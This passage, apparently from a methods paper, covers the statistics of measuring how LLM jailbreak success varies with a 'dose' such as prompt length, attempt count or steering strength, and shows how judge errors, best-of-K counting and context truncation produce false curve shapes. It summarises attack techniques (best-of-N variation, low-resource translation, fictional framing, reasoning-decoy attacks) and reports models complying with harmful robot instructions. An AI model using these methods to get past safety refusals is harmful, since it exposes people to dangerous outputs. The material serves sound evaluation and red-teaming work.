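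where *m* is the number of runs per goal at each dose, *B* is the variance between goals in the size of the change, and *W* is the sum of the average within-goal variances at the two doses. Miller gives this formula for comparing two models.

Suppose the rate falls from 80% to 40% on average, the fall varies between goals with a standard deviation of 20 points, and differences between goals account for half of the variance of a single run. Then *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.20. With one run per goal, the paired design needs 16 goals, while the unpaired design needs 27 runs per level.

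Under the same assumptions, the power of Failure-First's larger plan depends heavily on how many scenarios it uses. If the 20 runs per dose came from five scenarios, a *t*-test on the five changes, one from each scenario, would detect one arm of the U about 61% of the time. Spreading the same number of runs over 20 scenarios would raise that to about 93%, mainly because the *t*-test needs a much wider margin when it has only five changes.

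In Miller's example with 198 questions, a comparison of two models can detect a difference of 13.2 points with 80% power if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would produce as many answers as the ten repeats, but the detectable difference would fall to about 4.2 points.

Messing compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU. One was to ask every question three times. Another was to measure the sources of variation in a pilot of 30 questions, then spend the rest of the budget where it would reduce the error most, which meant using up the remaining questions before trying more wordings. At every budget tested, asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the pilot method did.

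New goals are not free, however. Somebody has to write them, check that they are comparable and decide what would count as success. List and colleagues derive the best number of repeats from these costs. Adapted to a study with *D* doses, their result is

*m* = √[(*W*/*B*) · (cost of a new goal) / (*D* · cost of one run)].

If adding a goal uses as much of the budget as 20 runs and there are five doses, the example above gives √(5 × 4), or about 4.5 runs per goal at each dose. This number doesn't depend on the total budget, so researchers can set it first and then add as many goals as the budget allows.

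Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, give another reason to repeat some runs. They want to estimate the average over exactly 4,400 planned runs, five for each of 880 coding tasks. If a model always succeeds or always fails at each task, one run per task gives the correct average, but single runs can't show whether the other runs would agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran each task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. This produced narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

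Those intervals apply only to the tasks in the test. To draw conclusions about new attack goals, researchers need only one run per goal to calculate a valid standard error, because the spread of results across goals already includes the randomness between runs of the same goal. A few repeats per goal are still useful for planning, since they show how much of the spread comes from differences between goals and how much from that randomness.

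### Which doses to run

If researchers are confident that an effect is a straight line, List and colleagues recommend putting half the sample at the lowest dose and half at the highest. For a parabola, they recommend a quarter at each end and half at the midpoint. These designs give the most precise estimates if the assumed shape is correct, but they cannot show that it is wrong. A two-dose study would miss any U whose ends are equally high. With three doses, some parabola always fits the observed rates exactly.

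When the total number of runs is fixed, adding doses leaves fewer runs at each dose, which lowers the power to detect a dip. Suppose researchers can do 135 runs in total, and the true rates are 80% at both ends and 40% at a middle dose named in advance. With three doses and 45 runs at each, the formula gives each arm a power of 99%. This drops to 91% with five doses and 69% with nine. But the three-dose study depends on choosing the right middle dose. If the true curve is lowest at another dose, the observed dip will be shallower, and the researchers may not detect it.

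The levels don't all need the same number of runs. The bottom deserves the most, because both arms depend on it. To minimise the total for a given precision, the bottom should have

√(2*v*₂/*v*₁)

times as many runs as each end, where *v*₂ is the variance of a single run at the bottom and *v*₁ the variance at an end. If the variances are equal, the ratio is about 1.4. For 80%, 40% and 80%, it is about 1.7, and 20, 34 and 20 runs are enough, a total of 74 instead of 81.

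A sensible compromise for the 135-run study with five doses is 31 runs at each end, 53 at the suspected turning point and 10 at each of the two doses in between. This raises the power per arm from 91% to 98%. Ten runs per dose won't give precise rates, but they can reveal a large jump where the researchers expected a smooth curve. In a paired design, the extra runs at the turning point should repeat goals used at the ends, because a goal that appears at only one dose cannot contribute a paired comparison.

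### A pilot and a fresh sample

All of these calculations require guesses about the true rates, the variation between goals, and the turning point. A small pilot study can supply them. It can also reveal practical problems, such as prompts that do not fit the context window or answers that the judge cannot classify.

After the pilot, researchers fix the doses, the number of runs and the analysis, then collect new data for the test. If they add the pilot's runs to the final sample, the chance results that made one dose look like the bottom of the curve will count again as evidence that it is. New runs of the same attack goals only partly solve this problem. A pilot with five goals may show a dip because of something peculiar to two of them, and further runs of those two would show it again. Testing a claim about attacks in general therefore requires new goals as well as new runs.

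The 25-run experiment could serve as such a pilot. Its results suggest comparing 2,000 tokens with zero and with 15,000, but they don't help much in choosing the number of runs, since the observed depth of the dip may be due to chance. It is safer to plan around the shallowest dip that would change a decision. If a robot company would pad short prompts only when this lowered the attack success rate by at least 20 points, the study should be large enough to detect a 20-point dip.

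### Checking the results along the way

Suppose a comparison ends with a p-value of 0.06 and researchers add more runs, hoping to get below 0.05. List and colleagues warn that this raises the rate of false positives. If there is no effect and researchers test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, stopping at the first significant result, they will find one about 14% of the time. With ten batches, the rate is about 19%.

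A group-sequential design corrects for this by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter significance threshold at each one. List and colleagues mention the two best-known versions. For five looks at an overall level of 5%, Pocock's method requires a p-value of about 0.016 at every look. The O'Brien-Fleming method requires about 0.000005 at the first look but only about 0.041 at the last, so a study that continues to the end loses little power.

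Evaluations of language models often stop at times nobody planned. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand financial price charts, gives reasons that include budget limits and providers withdrawing models. Ordinary statistical tests are invalid if the decision to stop depended on the results. Newer methods remain valid whenever the evaluation stops because they keep a running score of the evidence, called an e-process.

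A simple version works for one arm of a U. The researchers take a new attack goal and run it once with no added text and once at the suspected bottom. The score starts at 1 and changes as follows:

- If the attack succeeds only without the added text, they multiply the score by 1.6.
- If it succeeds only at the bottom, they multiply it by 0.4.
- If both runs have the same result, the score stays the same.

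If the added text does not lower the success rate, the first outcome is at most as likely as the second. The average multiplier is then at most (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1/40, or 2.5%, no matter how often the researchers check the results or when they stop. If the true rates are 80% and 40% and the two results in each pair are independent, the score reaches 40 after about 25 pairs on average. The five pairs at zero and 500 tokens in Failure-First's data would give a final score of at most 2.6.

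To test for a U, researchers need one score for each arm and can stop when both have reached 40. Because both arms have to pass, the chance of reporting a false U is still at most 2.5%. Researchers may also stop early if the scores look very unlikely to reach 40, which reduces power but cannot create false positives.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to test models on a growing number of samples, and guarantees the same limit on false rejections at every round. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies a related test to AI systems already in use, to detect when their rate of harmful events rises above a registered reference. The test's score averages over many possible higher rates, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess the size of the rise. The runs don't need to be independent, as long as the chance of a harmful event stays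 at or below the reference at every step when there is no attack.

*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* updates its valid score once for each independent group of related results, not once for each result. A safety study should likewise make only one update per goal, even if it runs that goal ten times at each dose. Stopping at the first significant result tends to exaggerate the depth of the dip, so the final estimate needs an interval that accounts for the stopping rule.

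### Estimating power by simulation

Formulas become unwieldy when a study has clustered runs, unequal numbers per dose and two arms to pass. Simulation handles all of these by running the planned study many times on artificial data:

1. Choose a plausible curve and decide how much the goals differ in difficulty and in their response to the dose.
2. Draw a set of goals from these distributions and generate successes and failures for every planned run.
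3. Apply the planned analysis, including the choice of turning point and the two tests.
4. Repeat the second and third steps at least 1,000 times and calculate how often the analysis finds a U.
5. Repeat everything with a flat curve and with several steadily rising or falling ones to check the rate of false positives.

With 1,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. In the last step, the rising and falling curves matter most, because a false U is more likely when one arm of the U is real.

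Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues planned a study this way in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026). People and a language model rewrote statements to mislead a classifier trained to detect lies. The main question was whether the difference between human and machine attackers depended on whether the original statement was true or false. Several attacks used the same statement and several statements concerned the same topic, so the data were clustered at two levels.

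Pfründer and colleagues used estimates of the effect and the variation from a pilot with 386 attacks to simulate 1,000 datasets for each candidate sample size. When they kept the pilot's statements and topics, the power was 76% with 304 attacks, 93% with 456 and 97% with 608. They also confirmed that about 5% of the simulated studies were significant when the effect was set to zero.

They didn't trust the size of the pilot effect, so they repeated the simulations with 75%, 50% and 25% of it. With the pilot's statements and topics, 608 attacks were enough for 80% power at three quarters of the effect, but half the effect required 1,216. At a quarter, none of the sample sizes they tried was large enough. They aimed for 650 attacks, which allowed for about 10% of the data being unusable.

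In the end they collected 660 and excluded 24%, mostly because rewritten statements were too short or had changed their meaning, or because participants failed attention checks. The remaining 501 still gave more than 93% power to detect the pilot effect at the planned significance level of 0.05. Their final analysis used a stricter level of 0.01, which would lower the power to roughly 83%. The effect was large enough that this didn't matter, but it could matter in a safety study with a shallow curve. The simulation for such a study should use the final threshold and allow for runs that crash or that the judge cannot score.

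For simpler cases, the evalci package by Chandrahas calculates power for a comparison of two success rates, either with a formula or by simulation. The simulation has a setting for how much question difficulty is shared between the two conditions. Chandrahas calls this setting a simplification, and a study of a U-shaped curve would still need its own simulation to include both arms of the curve.

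### When runs are expensive

Samples this large can be expensive. A single run may take an AI agent hours, and human experts may have to judge the result. If the dose is in the training data, each new observation requires training another model. Suppose the results of models trained at the same dose have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Even with unlimited test prompts, detecting a 4-point dip on both arms of the U would take at least six models per dose, and a 2-point dip would take 22.

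Cost is a weaker excuse for too few runs in text-only tests of small models. The 135 runs in the first row of the table are about a thousandth of the 135,305 results that Failure-First had collected across its projects. If the first word of the answer decides the outcome, researchers can also get more information from each run by reading that word's probability directly from the model instead of sampling an answer. In Miller's example with evenly spread rates, this removes two thirds of the variance. The method does not work for long answers or for models that reason before they respond.

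When a large study is too expensive, a small one can still answer simpler questions. One confirmed success proves that an attack can work at that dose, although one refusal does not prove that the model is safe. The 14 successes in the 25-run experiment are enough to show that the small model sometimes complies with harmful instructions to a robot.

Small studies can also rule out very large effects. Failure-First reports 2 successes in 5 runs at 500 tokens and the same result at 8,000. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends 46 points in either direction, so a rise from 20% to 90% is implausible. With 5 successes in 10 runs at each dose, the interval would extend 37 points. These limits would help a company judge whether a change in prompt length could turn a mostly safe system into a mostly unsafe one, but they are too wide to show whether the rate changes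 by 10 points.

A team with only 25 runs could also test two doses instead of five, comparing zero and 2,000 tokens with 12 runs at each. If the true rates were 80% and 40%, the formula gives about 59% power to detect the fall with the same one-sided test at 2.5%, compared with 29% for five runs per dose. The study could not show a U, but the fall is the part of Failure-First's result that would justify padding short prompts.

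## Curve shapes produced by the measurement

The sample sizes calculated so far protect only against chance. They are based on the assumptions that recorded successes are real and that only the dose changes between levels. If either assumption is false, the measured curve can change direction while the model's behaviour stays the same, and more runs only make the false turn more statistically significant.

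### Judges that err more at some doses

A judge can miss a harmful answer or count a harmless one as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as successes. If the true attack success rate is *a*, the expected measured rate is

TPR · *a* + FPR · (1 − *a*).

Suppose that at every dose, 20% of the answers are harmful and the judge catches 90% of those. But its false-positive rate is 30% at the lowest and highest doses and 5% in between.

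| Dose | True rate | Harmful answers counted | Harmless answers counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| Middle | 20% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
| High | 20% | 18% | 24% | 42% |

The model behaves the same at every dose, and the judge's errors alone produce the U. With five runs per dose, the U would rarely pass a statistical test. Each arm would typically be 3.1 standard errors from zero with 100 runs per dose, and 9.8 with 1,000.

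The formula can also be written as FPR + (TPR − FPR) · *a*. If the TPR and FPR are the same at every dose, the judge shifts and flattens the curve but cannot reverse its direction as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true U of 80%, 40% and 80% becomes a measured U of 78%, 54% and 78%. Detecting this shallower dip with 90% power per arm takes 77 runs per level instead of 27. If the rates vary with the dose, they can create a shape that isn't in the true curve or erase one that is.

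False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If 5% of attacks succeed, raising the false positive rate by 10 points raises the measured success rate by 9.5 points, while raising the true positive rate by 10 points raises it by 0.5 points.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this danger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two AI systems that each have a true rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet on average it measures a rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. If the two systems were neighbouring doses in one experiment, the measured rate would rise by 14 percentage points without any change in behaviour.

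A dose can change the judge's errors by changing what the answers look like. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured success rates fell as the tested models wrote longer answers, and consider judge error a plausible reason. They also cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

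Failure-First encountered this problem in March 2026, when it tested whether safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text) make attacks fail. It ran ten attack scenarios on three models with four versions of the prompt, for a total of 120 runs. A keyword classifier judged the answers by signs such as step-by-step formatting and missing refusal phrases. Failure-First's *We were wrong defenses do work* reports the results of having a language model judge the same 120 answers again.

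| System prompt | Keyword classifier | Language-model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| One-line instruction | 40% | 7% | 33 points |
| Five safety rules | 40% | 3% | 37 points |
| Instructions for detecting attacks | 30% | 7% | 23 points |

Models with safety instructions often discussed the attack at length before refusing, and the keyword classifier counted this discussion as compliance. Some refused in the format the attacker had demanded, returning valid structured data with "refuse" as the requested action. The classifier counted those as successful attacks too. Failure-First had used the classifier's results to conclude that simple instructions do nothing for permissive models, but then withdrew the claim. With 30 runs per version, the size of the protective effect remains uncertain. The gap between the judges is not due to random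 variation in the model's answers, because both judged the same answers.

Judges often disagree this widely about the same answers. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a free program that scans language models for weaknesses and judges most answers by fixed rules. The study applied a language-model judge to the same answers, about 23,000 from three models. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the categories. Changing the judge could move reported vulnerability scores by up to 33% in either direction. If the higher doses in an experiment bring in a different kind of attack, the judge alone could therefore produce a rise or a fall in the curve.

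Which of two judges is stricter can also depend on the attack, so results from one are hard to convert to the other. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight types of attack on three open models with 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into languages with little training data appeared to work in 96.0% of cases according to a list of refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that checked how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. But for an attack that puts the request in a fictional story, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model.

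Failure-First reports a false-positive rate of 30.8% for the language-model judge in the 25-run experiment. It also lists inconsistent judging across prompt lengths as a possible explanation for the U. If the judge's error rates were the same at all five lengths, the true U would be deeper than the measured one. With a true-positive rate of 90%, the measured 80% and 40% would correspond to true rates of about 83% and 16%.

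But those are averages, and each dose had only five verdicts. Suppose the model had complied in two of the five runs at zero tokens, and the judge recognised both. The judge would still have reported at least four successes 23% of the time, by counting at least two of the three harmless answers as successes. In a later check of its methods, Failure-First had human labels for only 76 answers from four models, and its automatic verdicts agreed with 84.2% of them. The labels covered only success or failure, so they could not validate finer categories such as partial compliance, which the "broad" rates include. An overall agreement rate also cannot show whether the judge errs more on long prompts than on short ones.

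### The retracted model-size finding

*Capability Does Not Imply Safety*, by Failure-First, described a U-shaped relationship between a model's size and its safety. Small models were supposedly not capable enough to carry out complicated attacks, and the leading closed models refused them. The medium-sized and large open models between them were capable enough to comply but not trained well enough to refuse. The main evidence for this drop in safety was Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, which appeared to fall for attacks that exploit a model's step-by-step reasoning in six of seven runs (85.7%).

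On 8 February 2026, Failure-First corrected the result. The original classifier had looked for keywords and mistaken helpful, step-by-step mathematical explanations for harmful compliance. A new test used 20 to 25 runs on each of eight models, with 1.2 to 120 billion parameters, and checked whether the answers contained usable harmful content. The success rates ranged from 4% to 17%, with 8% for the Llama model, and had no significant relation to model size. The models had typically answered the complicated decoy question and ignored the harmful request attached to it.

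Classifier error was a bigger problem than chance, even with only seven runs. The 95% Wilson interval for six successes in seven runs extends from 49% to 97%, and all of the corrected rates lie far below it. The interval accounts for chance in the sampling of runs but assumes that the classifier's verdicts are correct. Seven hundred runs with the same classifier would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong rate. A Failure-First policy brief gives the classifier's false-positive rate as 88%. If that is the share of harmless answers counted as successes, the classifier would have reported a success rate of about 88% for a model that never complied.

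The correction retracts the claim that larger models are more vulnerable to these attacks but still calls the U "directionally supported". Little of that support remains, because the only other result for a large open model is one success in one run, and the points on the curve came from different sets of attacks. The Llama model was tested only on the reasoning attacks, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters was tested on all types and scored 21% overall. The smaller model scored 57% on the reasoning attacks alone. Much of the apparent rise with size would therefore have appeared even if the two models were equally vulnerable. The policy brief leaves the question open and calls for more than 50 runs per model and type of attack.

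A keyword classifier is especially misleading when the dose is the model itself, because its error rate varies between models. In a larger comparison, Failure-First collected 4,875 answers that had both a keyword verdict and a language-model verdict. The language models confirmed only 32.7% of the successes flagged by keywords. The unconfirmed share was 98% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, though the data included only 21 answers from the Qwen model. The share was highest for models from Google and Anthropic, whose long, polite refusals resemble helpful answers.

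The unconfirmed share depends partly on how often the attacks really work, so it is not a false-positive rate. If the language models' verdicts are correct, the counts imply that the classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 73% over the whole collection. At those rates, a true dip of 40 points would appear as a dip of about 9 points, which differences between models could hide. In a later test of five leading models, Failure-First's *Heuristic vs FLIP frontier cohort* (2026) reports an average success rate of 86.0% when keywords are used to score the runs and 1.4% when a language model judges the same 498 runs.

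### One attempt or the best of many

Even with a perfect judge, researchers must still choose what to count. Many studies try each attack goal several times and count the goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. The resulting best-of-*K* rate can change even when the one-shot rate, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, stays the same.

If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability

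1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With 49 attempts, a goal with a one-shot rate of 1% succeeds at least once 39% of the time. This rises to 92% for a one-shot rate of 5% and almost 100% for a rate of 20%. Lowering the one-shot rate on goals that already succeed often and raising it on goals that almost never succeed can therefore increase the best-of-*K* rate sharply without changing the average one-shot rate. In the following made-up experiment, the dose changes only how widely success is spread across goals.

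| Dose | Goals that can succeed | One-shot rate on those goals | Average one-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| Middle | 25% | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| High | 60% | 33% | 20% | 60% |

One measure gives a flat line and the other a deep U, and both are correct. An attacker with 49 attempts would reach fewer goals at the middle dose, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model is more likely to refuse a given harmful request at that dose.

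Chouldechova and colleagues observed this kind of spreading in Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, including a range of temperatures, for a total of 240,100 answers from each of two model sizes. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and 49 attempts are enough for many of those prompts to succeed at least once.

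The experiment responded to an earlier study, which claimed that some settings make models more vulnerable. That study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 answers per prompt for its own method and a single answer for the rival. With 392 attempts, even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

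The same mismatch can arise within one dose-response curve. Long prompts cost more to run, so a team may try each goal 20 times at low doses and only five times at high ones. If every goal has a one-shot rate of 5% at every dose, the measured rate falls from 64% to 23%. An automated attack that stops when it runs out of time or money can also make fewer attempts at high doses, even if nobody planned it.

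Repeated attempts also increase the judge's false positives, because each harmless answer is another chance for an error. If the model never complies with a goal and the judge's errors are independent, a judge with an FPR of 0.5% wrongly records a success in 22% of sets of 49 attempts. With an FPR of 2%, it does so in 63%. This 1.5-point increase in FPR would hardly show up in a one-shot curve, but it raises the best-of-49 curve by 41 points.

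Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each of their 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three of their judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% according to the refusal-phrase list, 80% according to the trained classifier and 50% according to the language model. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition exposed real weaknesses that a single answer missed, but more than half of the requests that the phrase list counted as successes were not successes by the researcher's reading. Some of the answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

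### When the highest doses are a different treatment

In pharmacology, a larger dose means more of the same substance, but adding text to a prompt can also change the rest of what the model reads. Failure-First acknowledges that at the two highest doses of the 25-run experiment, the prompt overflowed the context window and lost its safety instructions.

The experiment therefore did not test whether 15,000 tokens of text weaken safety instructions. At both 8,000 and 15,000 tokens, the model would have received about 4,000 tokens of harmless text followed by the harmful request, so the success rates should be the same if truncation is the cause. The observed successes were 2 of 5 at 8,000 tokens and 4 of 5 at 15,000.

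This difference does not rule out truncation, since two sets of five runs can easily differ by that much. But if the model read nearly the same thing at both doses, the dose cannot have caused the rise between them that completes the U. Combined, the two doses had 6 successes in 10 runs, or 60%, with an interval from 31% to 83%. The two middle doses that fit into the window, 500 and 2,000 tokens, had 4 successes in 10 runs, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.66 for the difference. The right arm is then only a comparison between prompts with and without safety instructions, and it is far too small to show an effect.

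More runs would make this problem worse if nobody noticed the truncation. If removing the instructions really raises the success rate, a study with 1,000 runs per dose would show a highly significant rise between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, which a reader would mistake for a gradual effect of length. The success rate would jump where the window is full, and in a model with a larger window the jump would occur at a different length or not at all.

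The low end of the scale has a similar flaw. Between zero and 500 tokens, the prompt grew longer, but it also gained a description of the robot's work, and text now separated the safety instructions from the harmful request. Failure-First attributes the lower success rate to the description, but the distance between instructions and request could equally be responsible, and the experiment did not test them separately. Only the step from 500 to 2,000 tokens changed the amount of text and little else, and there the count stayed at 2 of 5.

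Other doses can also change in kind. A very high temperature can turn coherent answers into gibberish, and a limit on answer length can cut off a refusal that comes after a long discussion. If researchers drop prompts that fail to run at high doses, the remaining points cover a different set of goals. Removing the easiest goals from the middle of a flat curve would produce a U.

### Shapes that come from a finite set of goals

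A curve can also bend because the researchers ran out of goals. A dispute in 2026 concerned the best-of-*N* attack, which tries many random variations of each harmful prompt. The dose is the number of attempts, *N*. The success rate can only rise with *N*, so the curve cannot be U-shaped, but how fast it rises determines how well a model will resist an attacker with a large budget.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that one-shot rates vary between goals according to a Beta distribution. They derive that, for large *N*, the share of goals that have withstood every attempt is proportional to

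*N*^(−α),

where α is smaller when more of the goals are very hard. This is a power law, which forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. From 100 attempts per goal, their method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. Other researchers had reported that the line eventually bends and the remaining goals fall exponentially fast.

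Biroli (2026) disputes both descriptions in *Escaping Alignment*. Biroli attacked two Qwen models with 10,000 variations of each of 400 prompts. The slope of the supposed straight line, α, never settled, rising from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. The exponential bend did appear, but Biroli traces it to the number of prompts.

For a set of *P* goals, the share that withstands *N* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*N* over the goals. In an unlimited population there are always harder goals to slow the decline. A finite set has one hardest goal, with a one-shot rate of *p*min. When *N* is well above 1/*p*min, the others have practically all fallen, and what is left is

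(1 − *p*min)^*N* / *P*,

an exponential curve that describes a single prompt. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the prompts. Each subset followed the common curve until its own hardest prompt took over, and the break came later in larger subsets. If the bend were a property of the model, it would not have moved with the size of the set.

The choice of judge also changed the number of attempts at which the hardest prompt took over. For the smaller Qwen model, this happened at around 100 attempts with one automatic judge and only beyond 10,000 with a stricter one. The first judge flagged 4.4% of the answers, and the stricter judge flagged 0.3%. Human readers who checked a sample without knowing the verdicts found 14% of the first judge's flagged answers harmful, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's.

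The argument about the exponential bend is hard to dispute, because any finite set must eventually behave this way. It is less clear whether a power law holds before the bend. Biroli's predictions were more accurate than Feng and colleagues' at 10,000 attempts, but on the smaller model the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Biroli also tested only models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the main results come from one collection of prompts. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to the chosen set of goals and may change with a different set.

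A finite set of goals can produce a U-shaped curve when the dose can either raise or lower success on each goal. Suppose the dose has no average effect over all possible goals, but each goal's true rate shifts from dose to dose with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of five goals then shifts with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and over five doses the gap between the highest and lowest true averages is typically about 21 points. The order of the five averages is random, so about 12% of such sets produce a U. More runs of the same five goals would only measure that U more precisely. With 100 goals, the typical gap shrinks to about 5 points.

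### Catching the errors

Researchers can detect many of these errors after the experiment if they saved the answers. Failure-First could correct its claim about safety instructions because it still had all 120 answers. If a U disappears when a different judge scores the same answers, researchers should check the verdicts before trying to explain the curve. Agreement between two judges is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. In Biroli's audit, 88% of the answers that both automatic judges had flagged were harmful, as were 3% of those that both had passed.

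People can check the judge directly by labelling a random sample of answers from every dose, without knowing the dose or the judge's verdict. The sample has to include answers the judge did not flag, because any successes it missed are among them. Distinguishing a 5% false-positive rate from a 30% rate with 90% power takes about 44 harmless answers at each of two doses. If the true success rate is 20%, that means labelling about 55 answers per dose.

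The labels also allow a correction. Solving the judge formula for the true rate gives

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the measured U of 42%, 22% and 42%, the correction returns 20% at every dose, but it also widens the margin of error. With 100 runs at one of the outer doses, dividing by TPR − FPR raises the standard error from 4.9 to 8.2 points. If the FPR is estimated from 50 harmless answers, the uncertainty in that estimate raises the standard error further, to about 12 points, even when the TPR is known exactly. More runs cannot reduce the part of the error that comes from estimating the FPR on those 50 answers.

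Researchers can find out which feature of a dose matters by adding a placebo dose, which is text of the same length without the supposed active ingredient. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, studied attacks that fill a long prompt with examples. They found that random dummy text could also break down a model's safety behaviour, and that the length of the prompt mattered more than anything else they varied. Without the dummy text, the examples themselves would have seemed to be the cause. One kind of placebo may not be enough, since *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that the refusals of AI agents changed with the type and position of the added text as well as its length.

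The random text that Failure-First planned for its follow-up would have been such a control. If it lowered the success rate as much as the robot's work logs did, the description of the robot's work could not be the cause. The project also planned to repeat the safety instructions every 1,000 tokens, which would keep them inside the window at every dose. If the success rate at 8,000 and 15,000 tokens then fell, the earlier, higher rates at those doses were probably caused by the instructions missing from the window.

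Logging takes the least effort. For each run, the software can record how many tokens it sent, how many the model received, whether those included the safety instructions, how long the answer was and how many attempts were made at the goal. The context window given in a model's description is not enough to establish what the model received, because the software may apply a smaller one. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 with a window of 2,048 tokens, half the model's maximum. A log of the received text from the 25-run experiment would show whether the safety instructions were missing at the two highest doses.

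## What makes a change of direction believable

Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same 25 runs if one of them had a good reason to expect a U-shaped curve before the experiment. The odds of a hypothesis after an experiment are its prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results under that hypothesis divided by their probability under its rival. Both the prior odds and the Bayes factor depend on what people knew and predicted in advance.

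### Predictions made before and after the data

Suppose three people had each written down a theory before Failure-First ran its experiment. We compare each theory with a flat curve at some unknown rate, and give all unknown rates uniform priors.

| Theory written down in advance | Bayes factor against a flat curve |
|---|---|
| The amount of text matters, no shape stated | 0.6 |
| Both ends lie above all three middle doses | 3.5 |
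| The rates are 80%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 80% | 32 |

The results count slightly against the vague theory because it spread its probability over every possible curve. They support the exact theory most because its prediction could have been badly wrong. If the attack had succeeded in 4 of 5 runs at every length, the results would have favoured the flat curve by about 30 to 1. If someone writes down the same exact theory after seeing the counts, those counts can't prove it wrong, so the factor of 32 is no evidence for it.

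How likely the U seemed beforehand matters just as much. A reader who thought a U and a flat curve equally likely should now give the U a probability of 78%, while one who gave it only 5% should raise that to 16%. Failure-First had predicted a steady rise and explained the U afterwards, so its explanation gives no reason to start from 50% rather than 5%.

An explanation that came late can still be correct. It can earn support by leading to new predictions that fresh data could contradict.

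### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Gelman has argued that asking whether data show a U is usually the wrong question. Researchers typically explain such a curve as the sum of two effects, one that rises ever more slowly and one that falls ever faster. Gelman is more interested in measuring each effect than in whether their sum changes direction, but accepts that the turning point can matter, for example when someone wants to find the best dose.

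In a safety experiment, the two effects could be a model's willingness to comply and its ability to answer coherently. Suppose a stronger dose of steering makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests but also garbles its output. If the judge counts only coherent harmful answers, the attack success rate is the fraction of requests the model complies with multiplied by the fraction of those answers that are coherent.

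| Dose | Willing to comply | Coherent when complying | Attack success rate | Success rate for a sturdier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 27% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 45% | 36% | 72% |
| 5 | 90% | 20% | 18% | 81% |

Willingness rises with each dose while coherence falls, and their product, the success rate, follows an inverted U. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two effects, as in Gelman's description. The success rate starts to fall when coherence shrinks by a larger factor than willingness grows. Between the third and fourth doses, willingness grows by a factor of 1.33 while coherence shrinks to 0.56 of its previous value, so the success rate falls by a quarter.

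At the highest dose, the model agrees to 90% of harmful requests but fails to carry them out, so its lower success rate does not show that it is safer than at the middle dose. The last column shows a model that agrees just as often but stays coherent at least 90% of the time, and its curve never changes direction.

Separate measurements can also require fewer runs. By the formula for one arm, confirming the fall in the success rate from 48% to 18% with 90% power takes 47 runs at each of the two doses. Confirming the fall in coherence from 80% to 20% takes about 10 at each dose, or a few more with an exact test. At low doses the model rarely complies with harmful requests, so researchers would have to measure coherence on harmless requests and assume it is similar on harmful ones.

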